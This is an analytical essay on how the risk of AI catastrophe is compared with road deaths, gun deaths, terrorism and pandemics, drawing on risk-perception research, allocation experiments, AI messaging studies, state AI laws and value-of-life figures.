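People often compare risks to decide where to spend money. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested how well they do this. A total of 2,072 Americans who passed an attention check imagined running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three existential risks. For each risk, they saw the current chance of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that chance. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three disasters happened.

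The task is harder than it looks because humanity has to survive every risk. If the risks are independent, the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Suppose there are two risks, with survival chances of 40% and 70%, and spending the whole budget on either one would raise its survival chance by 20 percentage points.

| Spending | First risk | Second risk | Chance of surviving both |
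|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Everything on the second risk | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Half on each | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Everything on the first risk | 60% | 70% | 42% |

The money does the most good where it increases the chance of survival by the largest proportion. Twenty percentage points is half of 40% but less than a third of 70%, so the whole budget should go to the risk with a 40% chance of survival. More generally, Elga and colleagues show that money should go first to the risks with the lowest ratio of survival chance to the improvement the budget could buy.

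Participants spread their money too evenly. They tended to give more to risks that money could reduce more, but they gave too little extra to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple model of their choices, the effect of spending had about 80% of the weight it should have had, and the chance of survival had only about a quarter.

A second experiment described the same risks as the chance of avoiding disaster, and one version also gave the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. People's allocations were still no closer to the best ones. The extra factor seems to have confused people, since 59% failed the attention check in that version, compared with about a third in the others.

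Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one. The same concern applies to comparisons in general. Putting AI beside nuclear war, for example, can lead people to rank the two and split the money without asking which split leaves humanity safest.

The mistake matters less when the risks are low. The experiment used survival chances from 1% to 99%, many of them far lower than most people would give for any real danger. Suppose instead that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving AI and a 99% chance of surviving everything else, and that a budget could add half a percentage point to either. The overall chance of survival would be 89.60% if the money went to AI and 89.55% if it went to everything else. At these levels, how much the spending reduces a risk matters much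 more than how large the risk was to begin with, and participants were fairly good at taking the size of the reduction into account.

The starting risk is crucial for someone like Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. On that estimate, raising the chance of surviving AI from 0.01% to 0.02% would double humanity's overall chance of survival, while removing a separate 10% extinction risk would raise it by only a ninth.

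The participants were also ordinary members of the public, and the risks had no names or stories attached. Policymakers dealing with AI or pandemics might do better, or their political loyalties might make them do worse.

### Tests of messages about AI

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

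*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is a study of which messages would get people to act on AI risk rather than just worry about it. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risk, and their co-authors come from the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction risk seriously and want the public to demand regulation that would reduce it.

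In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, messages about jobs ranked highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

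Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this is partly because reminders of death make people defensive, and partly because people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. The second explanation fits the results better, because if reminders of death simply put people off, the messages about children should have been less effective too. Participants in the researchers' focus groups often brought up the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots, and the researchers think this is one reason the messages about children work so well.

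The study gives campaigners a reasonable starting point, but it only ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. The researchers did not include a control group that saw no message, or check whether participants went on to sign a petition or contact a politician. They also tested only three messages about extinction, a small sample of what anyone might say about it. One unpopular message lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

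The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the theme came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The focus groups also suggested that people who worry about their jobs often see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connect the worry to politics, which is a problem for a campaign that hopes to mobilise them.

An audience that chooses to hear about extinction can respond differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of 89 people at an event at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. They were unusually worried to begin with. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The survey had no comparable group of people who didn't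 attend, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the arguments and how much from being in a room full of worried people.

None of these AI studies tested a comparison with road deaths or gun deaths. To test one, researchers could show every participant Hubinger's 10% estimate and randomly add the road risk over the same ten years, the gun risk, or nothing. They would need to ask separately how large people think a 10% risk is, how likely they think extinction is, and what they would be willing to do about it, because a comparison could easily change the first answer without changing the other two.

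## Whether deaths society tolerates set a standard for AI

Sceptics who compare AI with road deaths often mean to suggest that people already live with the larger danger, so they have no good reason to object to the smaller one. Supporters of regulation use the same statistics to argue that governments should regulate AI, since they already regulate cars.

### "We live with road deaths"

The sceptic's argument has four premises:

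1. Road crashes kill about 36,640 Americans a year.
2. Americans accept those deaths.
3. AI is likely to kill fewer people than that.
4. Anyone who accepts one risk should accept every smaller risk.

If all four claims are true, the risk from AI is acceptable. The first is well established. The third depends on which AI estimate is correct, since Righetti's median of 12,000 added deaths a year supports it and Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction contradicts it.

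The second premise is mistaken because accepting driving doesn't mean accepting the deaths it causes. The 36,640 road deaths happened despite driving licences, speed limits, crash tests, seat belt laws and drink-driving laws, and officials keep trying to reduce the number. No government chose that number as tolerable. In 2022 the US Department of Transportation adopted the position that zero is the only acceptable number of road deaths.

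The premise is even weaker for gun deaths. About 62% of them are suicides, which raise different questions from a danger that strangers impose. Many Americans consider the toll a scandal and want stricter laws, while others oppose those laws on constitutional grounds without approving of the deaths. The toll persists partly because Americans disagree about what to do, so its persistence doesn't show that they accept it.

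The fourth premise fails even if the second is true. Exploding Takata airbags killed fewer than 40 people in the United States, about a thousandth of a year's road deaths, yet carmakers had to recall about 67 million of the airbags. People put up with the risks of driving because it gets them to work and to the shops. A defective airbag adds risk without any benefit, and safer airbags were available. Another problem with the fourth premise is that risks add up. Ten new products that each killed 30,000 Americans a year would all pass the sceptic's test, but together they would kill 300,000.

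A sceptic can fairly point out that AI also has benefits. But the sceptic is then arguing that those benefits outweigh AI's risks, and road deaths are not evidence for that.

The argument is much better when narrowed to the cost of preventing a death rather than the number of deaths. If a government won't spend $1 million to prevent a death on the roads, it needs a good reason to spend $100 million to prevent one from AI. The Department of Transportation publishes a figure that makes this comparison possible.

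### "We regulate cars"

The argument for regulation also assumes more than its slogan states: that governments regulate cars because cars kill people, that AI could kill people too, and that similar dangers call for similar treatment.

The number of deaths alone doesn't determine how strictly the United States regulates something. Guns killed more Americans than cars did in 2024, but the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission has no power to set safety standards for guns. Comparing AI with guns instead of cars also brings in a dispute about gun control that has little to do with AI.

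When Congress passed the main federal car safety law in 1966, crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year, and engineers knew from decades of accidents that seat belts would save lives. Nobody has comparable evidence about which rules would prevent an AI takeover.

This weakens the case for any particular AI rule, but it doesn't support waiting. Regulators could learn from car crashes because each one killed only a few people. They couldn't learn from an extinction that way, so if the risk is serious, they have to act on weaker evidence. The comparison with cars shows that a society can regulate a dangerous technology without giving it up, but not whether AI needs a reporting requirement, a licence or a ban.

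### Voluntary and imposed risk

The engineer Chauncey Starr made the most influential attempt to work out how much risk is acceptable from the risks people already run. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he assumed that trial and error had led society to a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of established activities. He compared the deaths per hour from activities such as hunting, flying and using electric power with their benefits, which he measured by what people spent on the activities or how much the activities added to people's incomes.

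Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as risks imposed on them. He also found that the acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Starr's factor of 1,000 would rule out most comparisons between AI and driving. The average American's road risk is about 107 micromorts a year. If that risk is voluntary, an imposed risk with the same benefit would be acceptable only up to about 0.1 micromorts a year. Righetti's figure for the added risk from AI, about 1.5 micromorts per person, is about 14 times that limit, though far below the road risk.

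However, the factor is doubtful. When Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975, they found a markedly different relationship between risk and benefit. The line between voluntary and imposed risk is also blurred. Many Americans can't get to work without driving, and drivers kill roughly 7,000 pedestrians a year. People who choose not to use a chatbot are still exposed to the risk that a company builds a system that escapes its control.

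Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's main assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking people about 30 activities and technologies. Participants thought that most of these should be safer. If they were right, existing death tolls show what society has failed to prevent rather than what it considers acceptable. Participants accepted higher risks from voluntary activities, as Starr had claimed, but also from familiar and controllable ones.

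### Dread and outrage

Slovic summarised a decade of this research in *Perception of Risk* (1987). One study asked people to rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, and two factors explained most of the variation in the ratings. *Dread risk* is high for hazards that people find frightening and uncontrollable, that could kill many people at once, or that harm some people for the benefit of others. *Unknown risk* is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to cause harm.

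People wanted stricter regulation of hazards that scored high on dread. Experts' judgements of risk followed expected yearly deaths much more closely. The table shows how three groups ranked some of the 30 activities and technologies, with 1 as the riskiest.

| | League of Women Voters members | College students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 4 |
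| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The public groups ranked cars and handguns among the greatest risks, but ranked nuclear power higher. AI catastrophe has many of the features that made people fear nuclear power, such as its novelty and the number of people it could kill. The public may therefore demand much stricter limits on AI than on cars, even if the expected deaths are equal.

Peter Sandman, the risk communication consultant who wrote about the 2016 extinction comparison, uses "outrage" to mean how angry or afraid a risk makes people. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, he explains that people feel more outrage when a risk is unfair, unfamiliar, memorable or under someone else's control, or when they distrust whoever is telling them about it. Car crashes score low on most of these. Sandman says people know that driving is one of the larger risks in their lives, but rarely think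 about it while they drive. He thinks traffic fines and children who made a fuss if their parents didn't buckle up did more than statistics to get people to wear seat belts.

Sandman also gives an example of two hazards with equal expected deaths but different levels of outrage. One kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country. The other has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade, which also averages 50 deaths a year (0.1 × 5,000 ÷ 10). He expects people to tolerate the first and reject the second.

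On this theory, the risk of extinction from AI should cause enormous outrage, but Sandman gives several reasons why extinction risks often don't. Some people find them too frightening to think about. Others see nothing they could do, feel that prevention is someone else's job, or treat an extremely unlikely event as impossible. People who aren't protesting about AI haven't necessarily accepted the risk.

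Whether dread should affect policy is a separate question. A critic can argue that a death in a car crash is as bad as a death in an AI accident, and that spending more on frightening risks leaves more people to die of ordinary ones. Slovic replies that the public cares about things that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as fairness and the threat to future generations. This reply is convincing for fairness and consent, which matter morally whether or not anyone is frightened. It is less convincing for unfamiliarity, because a risk isn't worse just because it is new, though it may be harder to estimate.

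### Which comparisons people accept

In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual to help chemical plant managers explain risks to people living nearby. It ranked risk comparisons by how acceptable those people were likely to find them. The AI examples in the table are not from the manual.

| Rank | Kind of comparison | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, most acceptable | The same risk at two times, different estimates of it, or the risk against a standard | Experts' 3% and superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 |
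| 2 | Doing something against not doing it, alternative solutions, or the same risk elsewhere | The chance of an epidemic with and without an AI advance |
| 3 | Average against peak risk, or one source of a harm against all its sources | Epidemics started by lone wolves against all epidemics |
| 4 | Risk against cost or benefit, other risks from the same source, or other specific causes of the same harm | AI-enabled epidemics against AI-enabled cyberattacks |
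| 5, rarely acceptable | Unrelated risks | AI catastrophe against road deaths |

The manual warned managers to use comparisons of the fifth kind with extreme caution. Neighbours who hear that a plant's emissions are less dangerous than driving may take this to mean they have no right to complain.

Emilie Roth and colleagues tested the ranking in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They asked four diverse groups of people to rate the acceptability of 14 statements about a plant that emits the toxic gas ethylene oxide. The manual had offered these statements as examples of its categories. They found no correlation between people's ratings and the manual's ranking.

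The test was limited because participants read about an imaginary plant and had no reason to distrust its manager, whereas the manual was for managers facing worried neighbours. Even so, the test is reason enough not to cite the ranking as proof that audiences reject comparisons with driving. A more reliable objection is that being smaller than the risk of road deaths doesn't make a risk acceptable, even if the whole audience likes the comparison.

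### The plane with a 10% chance of crashing

Some people who want stricter limits on AI compare it with flying instead of driving. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run the Center for Humane Technology, compared AI to a dangerous plane in a March 2023 talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*. They repeated the comparison later that month in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The three asked readers whether they would board a plane if half of the engineers who built it said it had a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board.

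The 10% comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them, about 17%, replied. The plane image is based on a question about extinction or severe disempowerment from losing control of AI, which fewer than 200 of them answered, with a median of 10%. As in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the question about AI advances in general had a lower median, 5%.

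The image is persuasive in one respect, because passengers wouldn't need to trust the 10% figure to refuse to board. If half of the engineers say 10% or more and the rest say zero, their average is at least 5%. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. A 5% risk is 500,000 times as high. Even if the engineers' average were a thousand times too high, the plane would be 500 times as dangerous as an ordinary flight.

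Price gives a real example of managers who dismissed their engineers' concerns. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while engineers questioned by the physicist Richard Feynman put the chance at about 1 in 100. The night before the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rockets' seals fail, but their managers overruled them.

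But the Challenger engineers had helped to design the part that failed. The people in the AI survey had published machine learning papers, but many had never worked on the most powerful systems, and none had past cases to study. Price replies that there were no large trials of the shuttle either, and that risk managers often must rely on rough expert judgements. This is a good reason to take the survey seriously, but not to treat its 10% like a measured crash rate.

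The image also leaves out the risks of staying on the ground. Most people would refuse to go on holiday on a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, but some would board it to escape a burning city. People who hope that AI will cure fatal diseases think that stopping it would lead to more deaths. A more serious flaw is that the essay presents boarding as an individual choice. If a few companies build dangerous AI, even people who refused the risk are exposed to it. This makes the risk look more like one imposed by others, which strengthens the argument for public control.

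Price suggests the aviation figure of 1 in 10 million as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the human species, but doesn't say whether it applies to each year, each AI system or the technology as a whole. The next table uses it as a yearly limit and compares it with a limit based on road deaths worldwide.

| | Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths per year |
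|---|---|---|
| Price's aviation limit | 1 in 10 million | 820 |
| Superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly | about 1 in 20,000 | about 400,000 |
| Limit equal to world road deaths | 1 in 7,100 | 1.16 million |

The superforecasters' estimate is about 500 times the aviation limit but within the road limit, which would allow a 1.4% chance of extinction per century. So even with this fairly optimistic forecast, whether the risk is acceptable depends on the choice of standard.

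Price considers the objection that a strict limit would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a disaster with a tiny probability. He answers that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This reply works today, but it would fail if better evidence lowered the estimates to one in a billion.

### Legal limits

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets an explicit line for AI harm. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's AI model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes from a single incident:

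- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes lawful federal activity and information already publicly available in a similar form.

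About 100 people a day died on American roads in 2025, twice California's threshold of 50 deaths for an AI disaster. But the threshold applies to a single incident, and the day's road deaths come from many separate crashes. Nearly all fatal crashes kill one or two people, so none of them would come close to the threshold.

A per-incident threshold identifies events severe enough to need special attention, while a yearly toll counts all the deaths. Suppose AI caused 1,000 accidents a year, each killing 40 people and seriously injuring no one else. The total of 40,000 deaths would exceed the US road toll, but no accident would cross California's threshold. An AI disaster that killed 60 people once a decade would cross it, although the average would be six deaths a year.

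SB 53's definition determines which dangers the largest developers must assess and plan for. It also doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident, whether 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. These developers must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

The 50-person threshold seems to have been a drafting choice. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill gave the threshold as more than 100 people. New York's first version used a similar number. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes that version's "critical harm" as death or serious injury for 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

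New York has since adopted California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, but it doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

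Illinois has also enacted a law on the most powerful AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The state definitions may not last, however, because a draft Senate bill from September would override state AI laws. The bill would also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). To block a release, officials would have to decide how much risk is too much, which the state definitions don't require.

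### Company limits and proposed thresholds

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher than California's. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The financial threshold is therefore at least $100 billion, 100 times California's. An AI accident that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall short of OpenAI's threshold for deaths.

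OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and requires safeguards when a model reaches them. It doesn't set an acceptable probability for such harm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise companies and governments on setting thresholds for intolerable risk. They recommend margins of safety to allow for uncertain estimates, and comparisons with a suitable base case to separate minimal increases in risk from substantial ones. They also count as intolerable some harms that a death toll would not measure, such as large-scale discrimination. Their advice is sensible, but they decline to draw exact red lines, which leaves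 the hardest decision to others. They also warn that estimates of rare catastrophes may give only a very broad range.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to turn the companies' different wording into common minimum thresholds. For cyberattacks, they estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from each success. They then subtract the harm that would happen without AI.

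Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. They estimate that if anyone could use a model this capable through an ordinary public service, cyberattacks would cause an extra $67.9 billion in damage a year. Safeguards would have to cut that damage to about 1.5% of the estimate (1 ÷ 67.9) to bring it below $1 billion.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that SB 53, the California law that sets the $1 billion threshold, applies it to one incident, while their estimate covers a whole year. Their largest category, phishing and stolen accounts, is about 1.92 million extra successful attacks that cost $10,000 each. Together these cost $19.2 billion, but each is one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Comparing a day of road deaths with California's 50-person threshold also sets a total from many incidents against a limit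 meant for one.

They chose most of the numbers themselves to illustrate the method, so the $67.9 billion is not a forecast. Their proposed threshold doesn't depend on that figure. They would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Outsiders can check such a result, but it doesn't measure how many people the model might harm.

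Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological attacks. They considered converting deaths into dollars, using a value from the US Department of Transportation, so that biological and cyber risks could be measured in the same unit. They decided to count casualties instead, because the conversion would add another number for people to dispute.

### The price of preventing a death

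The Department of Transportation's figure is a *value of a statistical life*, the total amount that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the value of a statistical life as $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The value was $9.1 million for 2012, and the department adjusts it for changes in prices and real incomes. The current figure makes one micromort worth $14.20, compared with $8.75 under the $8.75 million value that Righetti used.

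This value lets the department compare a road safety measure's benefits with its cost. A new guardrail that costs $5 million per death prevented is worth building, but at $50 million per death, the money would probably do more good elsewhere. In this limited sense, the government tolerates road deaths that would cost too much to prevent. The same test can apply to AI. A safeguard that prevented the roughly 500 American deaths a year in Righetti's added risk would be worth up to $7.1 billion a year to the United States.

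The value also gives a rough check on whether different limits treat money and lives consistently.

| Limit | People | Money | Deaths worth the same as the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 70 |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | At least 7,000 |
| Expert panel of Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion | 7,000 |

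At the department's value per death, the death and dollar limits in the state laws roughly match, and so do OpenAI's. The expert panel's limits don't, since $100 billion equals 7,000 deaths at that value, far fewer than the panel's limit of a million. The death and dollar limits may never have been meant to be equivalent.

Some people object to putting any price on a life. The usual defence is that every safety budget implies a price, since a government that limits its spending has decided not to pay for further reductions in risk. An explicit value at least lets voters see that decision and argue about it. The defence is good, but the method still rests on assumptions that matter for AI.

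One assumption is that money and deaths are interchangeable. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the $67.9 billion in cyber damage is equivalent to about 4,800 deaths, or 13% of the US road toll. Someone could use that figure in a headline comparing AI hacking with road deaths, although the model didn't predict any deaths.

Another assumption is that every life has the same dollar value. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had valued children's lives at twice the adult figure, but stopped doing so in February 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the agency there was "no sound rationale" for the higher value. A single value is simpler and avoids ranking people, but it treats the deaths of a child and a 90-year-old as equal losses.

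The calculation also leaves out who takes the risk and who gains from it. If an AI product brings its owners $20 billion and causes 1,000 deaths among people who never used it, the benefits exceed the $14.2 billion cost assigned to those deaths, even if the victims' families receive nothing. A higher price per death wouldn't solve this, because it is again the problem of imposed risk.

Finally, the $14.2 million value stops making sense for very large risks, as it did for Hubinger's 10%. Multiplying it by 8.2 billion people gives about $116 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's yearly output. The calculation also treats extinction as only 8.2 billion separate deaths.

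## Past death tolls and disasters that have not yet happened

Sceptics often argue that AI will kill fewer people than cars because it has killed fewer every year so far. Past deaths predict future deaths very well for some hazards and hardly at all for others.

### Why road deaths are predictable

American road deaths come from tens of thousands of separate crashes, and a crash in Ohio doesn't make one in Texas more likely. Random variation mostly cancels out in a total made up of many small, independent events. If each of the 36,640 deaths in 2025 had been independent, chance alone would typically have moved the total by about 191 deaths (the square root of 36,640), or 0.5%. Actual changes are larger, such as the 6.7% fall between 2024 and 2025, because factors like safer cars or more speeding affect many drivers at once. Even so, last year's toll is usually a good forecast of this year's.

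Other hazards are heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large events account for most of the harm. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) illustrates the difference with weight and wealth. Nobody weighs more than ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people.

Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance each year of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody. It kills an average of 10,000 people a year, about a quarter of the US road toll. The table shows what someone keeping records of it would see.

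| Disasters | Chance in a decade | Recorded deaths per year | Chance in a century | Recorded deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 0 | 36.6% | 0 |
| One | 9.1% | 100,000 | 37.0% | 10,000 |
| Two or more | 0.4% | 200,000 or more | 26.4% | 20,000 or more |

A decade of records could never give the true average of 10,000, because the hazard would look harmless in most decades and at least ten times as deadly as it is in the rest. Even a century of records would give the true average only 37% of the time.

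Years without a disaster are also weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose someone thinks a yearly risk of 1% and a yearly risk of 0.1% are equally likely. After ten years without a disaster, that person should still give the 1% figure a 48% chance of being right, and after a hundred years, a 29% chance.

### Terrorism and bathtubs

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many writers tried to calm people by comparing terrorism with household accidents. *Terrorism, Lightning and Falling Furniture*, by Phillips and Pohl, gives several examples. One is the Royal Statistical Society's international statistic of the year for 2017, which was 69, the average number of Americans killed by lawnmowers each year, compared with two killed by immigrant jihadist terrorists.

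The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart defend these comparisons in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018). They calculate that Islamist terrorists killed about six people a year in the United States after 2001, while 431 Americans drowned in bathtubs in 2011. They conclude that governments should spend limited funds on hazards that do more damage.

Critics reply that terrorism kills few people because security measures work. Mueller and Stewart looked at 124 Islamist plots against targets in the United States up to 2017, of which the authorities stopped 97. Most of the plotters were incompetent, and they think the toll might have risen to 12 or 18 deaths a year without those arrests. They estimate that American counterterrorism spending would have to save at least 11,797 lives a year to be justified.

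Their figures for terrorism of all kinds can be used to test how much the comparison depends on the choice of years.

| Period | US terrorism deaths | Per year | Compared with 431 bathtub drownings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2000 | 364 | 12 | Bathtubs kill 37 times as many |
| 2001 | 2,982 | 2,982 | Terrorism kills 7 times as many |
| 2002–2016 | 117 | 8 | Bathtubs kill 55 times as many |
| 2001–2016 | 3,099 | 194 | Bathtubs kill twice as many |
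| 1970–2016 | 3,463 | 74 | Bathtubs kill 6 times as many |

The year 2001 accounts for 86% of the deaths in 47 years. At the end of 2000, an analyst with 31 years of data would have forecast about 12 deaths for 2001, which was too low by a factor of about 250. Starting the count just after the attacks leaves out the most important event in the data. Bathtubs still killed more people over the whole period, so Mueller and Stewart's ranking doesn't depend on that starting date, although it widens the gap.

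Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, thinks such comparisons are wrong in principle. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he criticises people who dismissed Ebola because it killed only two Americans in 2016, fewer than died tangled in their bedsheets. He argues that if two billion people suddenly died, Ebola would be a likelier cause than bedsheets. One person's infection also raises the risk to their neighbours, unlike a drowning. Taleb adds that terrorism is rare because people pay attention to it, and could grow if they stopped.

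The journalist Justin Fox calls the comparison "the bathtub fallacy". *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism* (Anderson, 2017) quotes his argument that even 50 years of data may not be enough to predict next year's terrorism. Fox points out that American house prices hadn't fallen nationally for more than 50 years before 2006, and that people's belief they wouldn't fall made the crash worse. Baruch Fischhoff, who had tested Starr's work on acceptable risk, told Fox that "people who just look at the average are doing the analysis wrong".

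Mueller and Stewart reply that tornado deaths can vary twentyfold from year to year, yet people still analyse tornadoes. In *The curse of the Black Swan*, Mueller and Stewart (2016) also accuse Taleb of selection bias, because he defines extreme events as ones that had extreme consequences. They argue that the damage from such events comes largely from the reaction, and compare the 2001 attacks with the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight. The bombing killed 280 Canadians, almost the same share of Canada's population as the 2001 attacks killed of the US population. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, but didn't go to war.

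That is a good argument for reacting calmly, but it doesn't help predict how large the next attack will be. Tornadoes are also a poor comparison, because no tornado could kill a million people.

Whether terrorism kills more Americans than bathtubs, on average, depends on the chance of an attack far larger than any in the data. Suppose a nuclear bomb in an American city would kill 100,000 people. Terrorism would then kill more on average if the yearly chance of such an attack were above about 0.43%. Nobody can tell from past attacks whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%.

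Experts who tried to estimate the risk of a nuclear attack did badly. In 2004 the Harvard scholar Graham Allison wrote that a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next decade was more likely than not. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorism or other means, at 20% a year. Mueller and Stewart calculate that this implies a 91% chance over the 11 years to 2018, but no such explosion happened.

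These failures are a strong reason to want base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. Without them, a vivid story can lead people to almost any number. But the years without an explosion were much stronger evidence against Garwin's estimate than against a lower one. At a risk of 20% a year, the chance of avoiding an explosion for 11 years would have been only 9%, compared with 90% at a risk of 1% a year.

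### Flu and the coronavirus in early 2020

By late January 2020, the new coronavirus had killed 26 people, none of them in the United States. KFF Health News' *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You* compared it with seasonal flu, which had killed 6,600 Americans that winter and could kill 61,000 in a bad year. William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, said the coronavirus would be "a blip on the horizon in comparison" and called the risk trivial.

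The same article said that nobody knew how easily the virus spread, but that each patient seemed to be infecting about two others. In *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, a note dated 26 January, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) paid more attention to the spread. They called the outbreak "an extreme fat-tailed process" because the world had become more connected, and pointed to doubts that China's travel restrictions would contain it.

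President Donald Trump repeatedly made the flu comparison over the next two months. The FactCheck.org article *Trump's Deceptive Comparison of the Coronavirus to the Flu* (2020) collects his statements.

| Date in 2020 | Flu deaths Trump cited | US coronavirus deaths Trump cited |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 35,000 in an average year | 0 |
| 9 March | 37,000 in the previous year | 22 |
| 10 March | 8,000 so far that season | 26 |

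On 24 March Trump added road deaths to his comparison, saying that the country lost many more people to car accidents than to flu, but that nobody had told the car companies to stop making cars. By 9 September the coronavirus had killed 190,589 Americans, about five times both the 37,000 flu deaths he had cited and the number of people killed on American roads in 2019.

FactCheck.org objects that Trump compared a whole flu season with the first few weeks of a new disease. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the outbreak was growing. Flu's toll of 37,000 was about 1,700 times the coronavirus's toll of 22 on 9 March, but fewer than 11 doublings would close that gap. If deaths doubled every three days, that would take about a month.

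Trump apparently knew the comparison was misleading. On 7 February he had told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus might be five times as lethal as flu, and on 19 March he told Woodward that he liked "playing it down".

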